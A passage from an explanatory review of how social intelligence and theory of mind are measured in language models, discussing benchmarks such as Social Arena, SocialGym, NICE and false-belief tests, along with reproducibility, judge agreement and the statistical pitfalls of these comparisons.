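If the tests correlate at .80 with each other and at .90 with general ability, their correlation after controlling for general ability is (.80 − .81) / .19, or about −.05. General ability would then explain all of their apparent agreement. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this correction, so their finding that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable could mean that the two tests measure one ability, or that differences in general ability hide two narrower ones. Statistical models with several hidden factors can help distinguish these possibilities.

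Tests may also agree because they omit the same part of a construct. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) points out that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models use stories about false beliefs. These benchmarks could agree perfectly and still leave out the understanding of feelings, which many psychologists count as part of theory of mind.

### How social tests compare

Desai and colleagues included no benchmark of social intelligence. They left out tests that need human markers or several turns of conversation, which rules out Social Arena and SOTOPIA. But they released their data, so anyone with a new test could run it on some of the same models and compare the results.

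The best evidence from Social Arena comes from comparisons within the benchmark. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for different kinds of scene, such as those between friends, relatives, strangers, romantic partners, or a boss and a subordinate. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. To estimate how far rankings would differ by chance, they also split the data for each kind of scene in half and ranked the models on each half.

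For many kinds of scene, results on the two halves of that kind agreed well with each other but poorly with results on other kinds. A model that ranks high at talking to friends may rank much lower at talking to a boss. The definition, format and pool of annotators were the same throughout, so none of these can explain the difference. Two social intelligence benchmarks could therefore share a definition and a format and still disagree because one uses mostly dating conversations and the other mostly family arguments.

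Rankings for workplace, neighbour and business scenes did resemble those for conflict, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since many of those scenes are also conflicts. To that extent, the rankings agree because they include some of the same answers.

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, compared the same ten models on several kinds of social test. The models played 22 games whose rules determine who wins. Normal-form games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have players choose moves, mostly without talking. Economic games involve bargaining, trading or sharing costs. In hidden-role games, such as Werewolves, players try to find out who is secretly working against them. The rest involve bluffing or forming alliances. The researchers then correlated the models' Elo ratings with their scores on existing benchmarks:

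| Games | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | ToMBench (theory of mind) | FANToM (theory of mind) | ConfAIde (privacy) | PrivacyLens (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 competitive games | .79 | .89 | .83 | .17 | .28 |
| Hidden-role | .81 | .90 | .87 | .09 | .32 |
| Normal-form | .56 | .38 | .47 | .12 | .04 |
| Economic | −.05 | −.09 | .41 | −.12 | .61 |

The two theory of mind benchmarks give similar results for the games overall but not for economic games. The privacy benchmarks also differ most on economic games, with correlations of −.12 and .61, so whether good negotiators also seem good at protecting privacy depends on which privacy benchmark is used. But ten models are too few to be sure. The rough 95% interval is about zero to .90 for the correlation of .61, and about −.70 to .55 for the correlation of −.12.

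Model rankings also differed from game to game. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three games. In Google's Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked third at bluffing and the 27-billion-parameter model ranked last. He et al. found that bluffing, economic and normal-form games changed the overall order by more than chance would explain.

Social tests can also agree closely with tests that have different labels. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a τ of .80 between Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, so the two tests put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. EQ-Bench, an emotional intelligence test, agreed equally well with IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. General ability could explain either result.

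### Is social intelligence separate from problem-solving?

Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or almost unrelated to it. For example, they find that Qwen3.5-397B performs about as well as Qwen3-Max on science, coding and agent tasks but much worse on Social Arena. The same is true of GLM-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two pairs of models can show that the relationship between social intelligence and problem-solving isn't perfect, but not that it is close to zero. The 15 models in Social Arena form 105 pairs, and even if the two abilities correlated at .80, about a fifth of those pairs would typically rank in opposite orders, so examples like these would be easy to find. Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation for all 15 models, but they do report that smaller models, such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, ranked at the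 bottom, as one would expect if general ability helps.

The results from SocialGym also count against the claim, because the overall game rating correlated at .79 with MMLU-Pro. Even with only ten models, the rough 95% interval (.32 to .95) excludes zero. The models varied widely in size, which tends to raise such correlations, so a comparison among leading models alone might find a weaker link.

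But winning games and writing replies that annotators prefer are different skills, and even within SocialGym, how closely social skill is related to general ability depends on how social skill is measured. Performance in economic games had almost no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores. He and colleagues also measured how often models kept the secret in Chameleon and Spyfall, two hidden-role games in which one side must protect a secret word or location. This rate correlated at .34 to .51 with general knowledge benchmarks, but at .85 and .91 with FANToM. A researcher could use these figures to argue that social intelligence is closely related, moderately related or unrelated to general ability.

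Wang and colleagues could test their claim by correlating their 15 Elo ratings with the same models' scores on a problem-solving benchmark, but people would still disagree about which result to hope for. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) treats social intelligence as theoretically distinct from reasoning and predicts no correlation between them. By that standard, a correlation of .40 would suggest that the social test was partly measuring reasoning. Psychologists who expect different forms of intelligence to correlate at least modestly would be satisfied with the same figure.

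## What it means to reproduce a result about a contested construct

Two benchmarks can give conflicting results about social intelligence even if each one's results are reproducible. Reproducing a result can mean at least three things. To reproduce the finding by Qi and colleagues that leading models outscored people on NICE, another team could give the same models the same 137 items again. It could keep the situations but change the prompt, the answer format or who marks the answers. Or it could write new items from the definition in NICE and test whether models still outscore people.

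| What the second team does | What it needs to know | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same items again | The items, answer key and settings | The score is unstable |
| Changes the prompt, format or judge | Which changes should make no difference | The score depends on irrelevant details, or the change was relevant after all |
| Writes new items | The definition | The claim holds only for the original items, or the new items test something else |

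### Running the same items again

Researchers can repeat a test without agreeing on what it measures. A psychologist who rejects the definition in NICE can still run the items and compare the scores. Qi and colleagues make this fairly easy by listing the exact version of each model, the prompt and the date of the test. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

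Over the three runs, 47 of the 60 pairings of a model with a communication item (78.3%) gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues compare this with 25%, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. That figure is easy to exceed, because a model at a temperature of zero should give nearly the same answer every time. The variation in the other 13 pairings is more surprising.

This stability is evidence of reliability but not validity. Suppose someone replaced the answer key with random rankings. A model that always puts the three responses in the same order would still get each item always right or always wrong, so the results would look about as stable.

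Even an exact repetition of NICE depends on using the same random seed, which is easy to miss. Each item comes with three to six possible responses, and the software randomly picks one good, one middling and one bad response to show. The software fixes the seed, a number that makes these choices repeatable, so a team that used a different one would be giving a slightly different test.

### Five models or fifteen

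Qi and colleagues also use the repeated runs to support their claim that models beat people. To check whether the 4.7-point gap could be due to chance, they count three runs each of five models as 15 models and compare them with 14 people. But the sample is still five models, just as testing five people three times each would still give a sample of five people.

The repeated runs added almost no information about how much models differ. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.6 points across the 15 runs. If the runs had varied independently, averaging each model's three scores should have reduced it to about 3.6/√3 = 2.1 points, but the five averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

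The test they used divides the gap between two groups by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is each group's average, s its standard deviation and n its size. With 15 runs, t is 3.80, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if models and people were equally good on average. With five models, t falls to about 2.7 and the probability rises to about .035. The 95% interval for the models' lead then runs from roughly half a point to nine points. So the claim survives, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

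People's 9-point lead on communication is less certain. The published interval barely excluded zero, and with five models it runs from about −0.3 to 18 points. This change is small, because runs of the same model differed by more than that on communication, where a single item is worth 8.3 points.

The right number also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to know about these five models doesn't need to treat them as a sample, so the uncertainty comes from the people and the items. A claim about leading models in general, however, rests on a sample of five that is hardly random.

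### Changing the prompt or the format

Changing the prompt or format is a fair test of a result only if the change shouldn't affect it. Desai and colleagues could check this because 14 of their benchmarks and three of their models also appear in HELM, a large benchmark study from 2022. HELM included worked examples in its prompts and used a temperature of zero, while Desai and colleagues gave no examples and used a temperature of 1. Their rankings correlated with HELM's at an average of .74 on ten of the benchmarks and .25 on the other four.

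These figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, .5, −.5 or −1. The researchers also chose the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, which guaranteed a low average. They checked for disagreement only among the eight benchmarks with free-text answers, and the four that passed matched HELM's order almost perfectly. Those four and the six multiple-choice benchmarks together averaged .74, so the six must have averaged only about .6.

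The models' answers are better evidence that format caused the trouble. On Dyck, a test of completing bracket sequences, the software could not mark any of one model's answers. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the prompt required a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for a route, so a model that followed the prompt would get them wrong. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

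Nobody thinks that reasoning includes guessing which replies the software will accept, so Desai and colleagues could reasonably drop these benchmarks. Fewer cases are this easy for social intelligence. Suppose Social Arena's ranking changed when models wrote only a character's reply, without the thoughts that normally come first. Wang and colleagues could object that the new version leaves out reasoning about mental states, which is part of their definition. Anyone who defines social intelligence as getting along with others, as Moss and Hunt did, would see no reason for the missing thoughts to matter and would count the changed ranking as a failed reproduction.

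In longer conversations, researchers can also change who plays the other person. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues with AI customer service agents for a shop. Changing which language model played the customer changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated customers were also politer than real ones and asked more questions. This could matter for role-play benchmarks such as SOTOPIA. Handling a rude customer is arguably a better test of social intelligence than handling a polite one, so the customer's manners may not be an irrelevant detail.

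### Changing the judge

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could replace their human annotators. Experts labelled 152 pairs of replies from Social Arena as "A is better", "B is better", "both good" or "both poor". Four LLM judges chose the same label as the experts in 43% to 45% of cases, compared with 84% for the human annotators. With 152 pairs, each judge's figure could easily be off by eight points, so the test can't show which judge is best, but the gap between the judges and the annotators is much too large to be due to chance.

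In the main dataset, about 44% of the annotators' votes went to reply B. If the experts' labels split the same way, a judge that always answered "B is better" would have done as well as the four models.

But the comparison was probably not entirely fair. The annotators had detailed written rules, worked examples and feedback on their mistakes. The judging prompt in the paper's appendix, presumably the one used for this test, has fewer rules. It mentions empathy, believable changes of mood and not making excuses for a cheating partner, but omits the penalty for inventing facts and the rule against compromises that look weak and cause trouble later.

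When a case depended on one of the missing rules, an LLM judge had to rely on preferences acquired in training, which amount to an unstated definition of good social behaviour. The results don't show how many of the mismatches this explains. A judge may have preferred a conciliatory reply where the experts wanted a firm one, or it may have shared the experts' standards and applied them badly. Some mismatches may also be disagreements about whether a pair was a tie, which matter less than picking the wrong winner.

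A judge that often disagrees with experts about single pairs could still rank the models correctly. Suppose experts prefer model A's reply to model B's in 60% of pairs, and a judge reverses their choice at random in 30% of pairs. A then wins

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of the time, and with enough pairs it would still rank above B. But if the judge's mistakes mostly favour gentle replies, a model that writes gently will move up the ranking. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether using LLM judges would change the order of their 15 models.

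Desai and colleagues changed the judge on four benchmarks that test refusal or over-refusal, marking the same answers again with a model from a different company. All nine of their main results held, and none of the figures behind them changed by more than .06. This is reassuring about refusals, which are usually easy to recognise, but it is weaker evidence about social replies, where the judge has to decide what counts as good behaviour. The nine results also describe patterns across many benchmarks, so they could hold even if some models' rankings changed on one of them.

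Human annotators are not a fixed standard either. In Social Arena, two annotators who judged the same pair gave the same label about 57% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since most votes went to one of two labels. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Given how often annotators used each label, they would have agreed about 36% of the time by luck, which makes κ about .3. Wang and colleagues call their annotators highly consistent, but they compare them with people choosing among the four labels entirely at random. Caban recommends at least .67, on a closely related measure, even for exploratory work.

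The final ranking is steadier than this figure suggests because it uses a majority vote and averages over many pairs. With a contested construct, annotators may also disagree because they have different ideas about how people should behave. Stricter rules would raise κ, but partly by making annotators adopt one of those ideas. If every annotator learns never to sympathise with a character who has stolen something, they will agree more often, even if that rule has nothing to do with social intelligence.

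Caban also points out that raters who all see the same distorted evidence can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Agreement is still worth reporting, because without it readers can't tell how much a score depends on who marked the answers. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

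### Writing new items

If models also outscored people on new items written from the same definition, that would show the original result did not depend on one set of questions. But nobody could tell whether new items belonged in a benchmark that names its construct without defining it.

NICE does have a definition, which it divides into 34 narrower abilities, so another team could try this. But the evaluators who checked the original items thought some fit their intended ability better than others. Items on self-consistency averaged 4.6 out of 5 for fit, and items on learning by observation averaged 3.8. If new items on learning by observation gave a different result, it would be hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new items didn't measure that ability.

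Wang and colleagues published their prompts and filters, so another team could generate thousands of new scenes for Social Arena. But the filters are much narrower than the definition. They reject realistic scenes in which nobody needs an immediate answer or a character could walk away, and they reject disagreements about small things, such as where colleagues should order lunch.

A team that had only the published definition might well include the lunch scene, since choosing a restaurant together requires people to work out what others want and behave suitably. If the models then ranked differently, Wang and colleagues could object that the scene was too trivial to test social intelligence, and the other team could reply that it met the published definition. Both would be right, because the filters are part of the operational definition even though the published one doesn't mention them.

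The best-known attempts to vary the items for AI use altered versions of classic false-belief stories. Psychologists have much more experience of repeating such tests with people. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, combined results from 90 studies of 27 tasks. Among other things, they looked at internal consistency, or how well the items in a task agree with one another. If the items agree closely, another set of the same kind would probably give similar scores.

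Psychologists often accept an internal consistency of .70 in early research and prefer at least .80. The table shows averages for people without a psychiatric diagnosis.

| Task | What people have to do | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Hinting Task | Work out what someone means by an indirect remark | .55 |
| Short Story Task | Reason about false beliefs | .66 |
| The Awareness of Social Inference Test, part three | Infer intentions from videos | .73 |
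| Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition | Infer intentions from a film | .78 |
| Faux Pas Test | Notice when someone has made a social blunder | .89 |

Loose definitions could explain the low figures, because a loose definition lets in items that test different abilities, and people who do well on one such item won't necessarily do well on the next. Tsui and colleagues regard poor internal consistency as a sign of imprecise measurement, but they didn't test whether loose definitions cause it. They checked whether reliability was related to factors such as the participants' age and education, the size of the study and its publication year. They didn't check whether it was related to how precisely each task's developers had defined the ability.

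Reliability also depends on who takes the test. The Hinting Task had an internal consistency of .55 for people without a diagnosis but .71 for people with schizophrenia. One possible reason is that the second group varied more in ability. In classical test theory,

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

If the errors have a variance of 4 in both groups, and true ability has a variance of 5 in one and 10 in the other, reliability is 5/9 = .56 in the first and 10/14 = .71 in the second, even though the items are equally good. A social intelligence benchmark could likewise look reliable across models of all sizes but be too unreliable to separate the few leading models a company is choosing between.

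### Publishing every answer

Several of these checks would be easier if researchers published all of a model's answers instead of only its average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should become the norm. A release would contain each item, the exact input and settings, the model's response and its score, all in a standard format. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The archive includes EmoBench, one of the emotional intelligence benchmarks.

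Researchers have already used the archive to find a problem that average scores would have hidden. One part of bAbI tests basic deduction. A puzzle might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. So the scores depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, which has little to do with deduction.

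A full release for NICE would let readers redo the comparison between models and people item by item, instead of relying on averages. For Social Arena, it would let anyone have a new judge mark the existing replies and see whether the ranking changed, without paying to generate the replies again. Publishing the exact inputs would also make it easier to tell whether two teams got different results because of their prompts.

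Some standard uses of item-level data are risky when the construct is contested. Test designers often check whether models that do well on an item also do well on the rest of the test. If the better models tend to fail an item, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends examining it for ambiguity or a wrong answer key. In NICE, though, the two models with the best overall scores did worst on communication, and Claude, which came last overall, did best. This check would probably make many of the communication items look faulty.

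Qi and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a sign that communication is a relatively independent skill. With only five models, the pattern could also be due to chance. But someone who deleted those items because of the statistics would have removed communication from the definition of social intelligence, perhaps without noticing. The data could show that communication doesn't correlate with the other abilities, but not whether it belongs in the test. Even a complete set of answers couldn't show what a benchmark leaves out, because it covers only the questions that were included.

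The main objection to publishing test items is that they may end up in models' training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests withholding some items, checking who gets access, or delaying release for a fixed period. It also points out that developers can only filter test items out of their training data if they know what the items are. Each team should have little extra work, because the answers already exist and mostly need converting to the standard format, although somebody has to maintain the archive.

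Leaks are especially dangerous for a benchmark as small as NICE. If developers trained their models on its 137 items, even by accident, high scores would mean little. Researchers would then need new items and would have to agree on which ones fit the definition.

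## What a higher score shows: the case of theory of mind

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models have theory of mind, although they mostly accept one another's test results. Models have passed story-based tests that psychologists use with children, but failed slightly altered versions of them. Some researchers take the passes as evidence of theory of mind, while others take the failures as evidence against it.

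### The popcorn bag

In a false-belief story, a character believes something that isn't true. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In another, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the question is where the character will look for it. Children usually start to pass such tests between the ages of four and six.

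Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 tasks of this kind. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and the second solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do. A later version, davinci-003, solved 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes as the level of a nine-year-old.

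*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the final version of the study, used a much harder test, and the same model, davinci-003, solved only 20% of the tasks. Each task now had eight stories: a false-belief story, three similar ones in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so it couldn't succeed by always assuming that the character is mistaken.

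The new rule alone can't explain the drop. A model that gets 7% of stories wrong can fail at most 8 × 7% = 56% of tasks, so davinci-003 must also have done worse on the new stories.

The rule also magnifies differences between models. If a model gets each story right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it solves a task with probability p⁸. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, again about as many as six-year-olds. Assuming independent mistakes, davinci-003 got about 82% of single stories right and GPT-4 about 96.5%, so a gap of less than 15 points on single stories could produce the 55-point gap in the final scores.

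*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to the stories. In the best-known one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the food on the label. Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give striking failures more weight than a good average. In a larger test by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container questions correctly. Guessing between the two foods would have scored 50%, so the models were biased towards the label.

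FORRT's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Ullman's paper as a failed replication of Kosinski's study. But Ullman changed the stories so that the right answer changed too. The models' failures on the changed stories are evidence against the claim that they had theory of mind, but not against the scores Kosinski reported.

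In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Critics replied that many of the tests came from earlier studies and were probably in GPT-4's training data. People also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, though they still outperformed the models, so the alterations are less trivial than they look.

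### The step that GPT-4 was missing

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out why models fail when the container is transparent. They added different pieces of information to 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
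| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56% |

Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference, but telling it that the character recognised the contents raised its score to 90%. The last two rows show that longer text and the mention of a mental state explain only part of this gain.

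Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute these errors to gaps in knowledge of the physical world. A model that has only read about transparent bags, they suggest, may not infer that people can see what is in them. The results fit this explanation poorly, because spelling out the physical fact didn't help. GPT-4 mainly needed help inferring that a character who looks at something knows what it is, which is an inference about the character's mind.

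So whether GPT-4 failed a test of theory of mind depends on whether that step is part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues say it arguably is. They conclude that the models do more than match patterns but are less robust than people. Someone with a narrower definition could say GPT-4 reasoned correctly once it had the missing fact. But the added sentence gives away most of the answer, since a character who recognises ice cream won't believe a label that says "jam".

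Later models have had mixed results. *A T-o-M test*, a forum post, reran Ullman's prompt. Claude 3 Opus correctly answered "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". This is only one prompt, and it had been public since February 2023.

### Giving the same answers or using the same method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to a difference in definitions. Under a behavioural definition, a model has theory of mind if it sees an action and infers the same mental state that people would. Under a computational definition, it must also make that inference by the same method as people.

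A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who works them out, as long as the table contains the numbers. The program satisfies a behavioural definition of multiplying but not a computational one.

| Result | If theory of mind means giving human answers | If it means using the human method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solves 75% of Kosinski's tasks | Evidence for it, at about the level of six-year-olds | Weak evidence, because other methods could give the same answers |
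| Models fail when the bag is transparent | Evidence against it for stories of this kind | Evidence that the method differs |
| People also do worse on altered stories | The model has less to match | Mistakes alone don't prove that the method differs |
| GPT-4 succeeds when told that the character recognises the contents | It gives human answers if it has some help | It may be missing one step of the method, not all of it |

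Both sides can accept every result in the table. Hu and colleagues point out that both can be right, because researchers who say models have theory of mind mostly rely on models giving the same answers as people, while those who deny it mostly use altered stories to show that models reach their answers differently from people.

But a model that answers "chocolate" when people answer "popcorn" also fails to match their behaviour, so its answer counts against it under both definitions. Someone who accepts the behavioural definition can say that the model has theory of mind only if the definition covers a limited range of stories. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many kinds of situation a model must handle.

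Hu and colleagues prefer the computational definition because no test can cover every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But psychologists disagree about which method humans use. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to reason backwards from an action to the mental states behind it. They may imagine what they would do themselves, or they may respond directly to visible cues. A model that responded directly to cues would be using a human method if the third account is right, but a shortcut if either of the others is.

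Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories designed to defeat shortcuts such as repeating the most recent item. According to the paper, models keep a character's belief separate from reality by controlling how information reaches a shared internal slot. If so, the models represent the difference between belief and reality, which a table of stored answers would not. But this doesn't show that people represent the difference in the same way.

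### Predicting rock without playing paper

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) focus more on whether a model uses its predictions of other people's behaviour than on how it makes them. They call the ability to predict this behaviour "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to it "functional theory of mind". They argue that most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind.

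The main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock 100 times in a row. After a few rounds, anyone who has noticed the pattern should always play paper. Several models correctly predicted rock but kept playing all three moves about equally often.

To measure this, Riemer and colleagues use regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best possible player would. Over T rounds, the average regret is

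(1/T) × Σ(r* − r),

where r is what the player earns in a round and r* is what the best player would earn. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Playing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, while always playing paper earns 1, so the regret is 1 per round.

The table shows results against opponents who repeated one move for 100 rounds. The middle column shows what the regret would have been if the model had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

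| Player | Predictions correct | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The first three models predicted well but played badly, and so did Mixtral in two other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mixtral predicted 97.8% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.95, and acting on its predictions would have reduced that to 0.10. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, it predicted 97.3% of moves, but its regret was 2.06, compared with 0.22 if it had acted on its predictions.

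DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, had the opposite problem. It played very well but often gave the wrong answer when asked what its opponent would do. Its play was less dependable against partners who reacted to its moves, with regret rising to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors and 4.79 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

One could defend the first three models by saying that playing all three moves equally is the safest strategy, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against the worst possible opponent, but reply that an assistant has to deal with the people it actually meets.

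### Is bad play a failure of theory of mind?

A model that predicts its opponent will play rock but doesn't play paper may understand the opponent well enough and have trouble with something else, such as planning or working out which move scores highest.

Riemer and colleagues' results support this objection. In one experiment, they told LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to do, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors, 1.34 in Battle of the Sexes and 0.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simple learning program, which had to learn its partner's habits, had regret of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.09. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the model had difficulty reasoning over long prompts, which is a different problem from failing to understand minds.

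They don't answer this objection directly, but they do say that researchers should define a capability by the problem it solves, not by the method. They also say that functional theory of mind is what matters when people let an AI system act for them. That is a good reason to test how well models adapt to others, but not necessarily to call this theory of mind. The simple learning program only keeps a record of moves and rewards, yet it adapts better than most of the language models, so by the functional definition it has excellent theory of mind in this game.

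A further experiment could help settle the matter by replacing the opponent with a machine that shows the same symbol every round and rewarding the model for picking the symbol that beats it. If the model did just as badly, its problem would have nothing to do with other minds.

Other researchers have included planning in their tests. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to make others believe something. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in an environment. A low score on any of these tests could likewise come from poor planning or from misunderstanding other people.

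### GPT-5 against people

At least one newer model plays simple games much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and 172 people played rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents. One didn't reason about the player, another did, and the third also allowed for the player reasoning about it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

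In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In the employee role, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three other models earned less than people, but improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though fewer than half of its predictions were correct. As with DeepSeek-R1, play could improve without more accurate predictions.

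The comparison with people was not quite even. The models' prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. People also had only three seconds to choose a move in rock-paper-scissors, while the models had no time limit. Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from not having to remember past rounds or choose quickly.

Sohail and colleagues also looked for evidence of how the players reasoned, by testing which of several mathematical descriptions of reasoning best predicted their choices. In the inspection game, the same description fit best for people and GPT-5: a player who considers how their own choices influence the opponent. But when the researchers used this description to simulate play, it closely matched how often people switched between working and shirking (48% simulated, 46% actual) and underestimated how often GPT-5 did (43% simulated, 53% actual).

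In rock-paper-scissors, one description scored best for people and another for GPT-5. But the one that scored best for people fitted GPT-5's choices just as well as the other, and scored lower only because the researchers penalised it for being more complicated. These results therefore can't establish whether GPT-5 and people reason in the same way. Both could also be using a method the researchers didn't test.

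### Where a gain can come from

A higher score on a theory of mind test may mean better theory of mind, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

| What may have changed | A comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | New stories of several kinds, after ruling out the explanations below |
| General ability | Similar problems that involve no minds |
| Familiarity with the format | The same question in several formats |
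| Exposure to the items | Public items and new ones of equal difficulty |
| The scoring | Old and new answers marked by the same rule |

To check whether a higher score reflects general ability, researchers could pair the popcorn story with one about a photograph that has gone out of date. Both require keeping track of something that no longer matches reality, but only the popcorn story involves a belief. If a new model improves equally on both, it probably hasn't improved at theory of mind in particular. This check matters because larger models tend to be better at many things. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott et al., 2026) tested 41 models from five families and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what characters know. But if understanding minds relies partly on general reasoning, a gain in general reasoning may be a real gain in theory of mind, which the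 comparison could wrongly discount.

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked about the same conversation in different ways to separate theory of mind from familiarity with a format. In one example, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The questions all depend on who heard what, and include what breed Kailey would think the dog is, which people know the answer, and whether a particular person knows it. Training a model on the benchmark improved its answers, and it outscored people on some types of question. However, it was still much less likely than people to answer all the types correctly for the same piece of information.

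Exposure is harder to rule out, especially for models that companies keep updating. In one form, which Hu and colleagues call "training away," researchers publish a question that a model gets wrong, and the company then trains the model on it. This is like adding another product to the stored multiplication table. Suppose a new model raises the score on public items from 60% to 90%, but on equally difficult new items only from 58% to 66%. About 8 of the 30 points then reflect an improvement that extends beyond the published items. To guard against exposure, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write new stories for the study. But new stories can still follow a familiar pattern, so the format needs checking as well.

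Davinci-003's fall from 93% to 20% shows how much the same model's score can change. Two benchmarks can also differ on what a task involves. *CogToM* (2026) interprets one task so differently from ToMBench, an earlier theory of mind benchmark, that it goes back to the psychological literature for it. A model that scored higher on CogToM's version than on ToMBench's wouldn't necessarily have improved.

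### What "above human level" means

Whether a model is above human level depends partly on which people take the test. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds in Kosinski's study and adults on some of Strachan and colleagues' tests. On ToMBench, which used new items, it scored about ten points below people. These results are compatible because the studies tested different people and used different questions.

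The models' lead over Huang and colleagues' graduate student also depends on the definition. It disappears in some of the detailed SI-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen 2.5 Max | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other person's motivation | 8.04 | 7.62 | 5.20 | 5.68 |
| The cause of that motivation | 8.01 | 7.57 | 5.15 | 5.41 |
| The other person's emotions | 9.06 | 8.95 | 7.15 | 6.99 |
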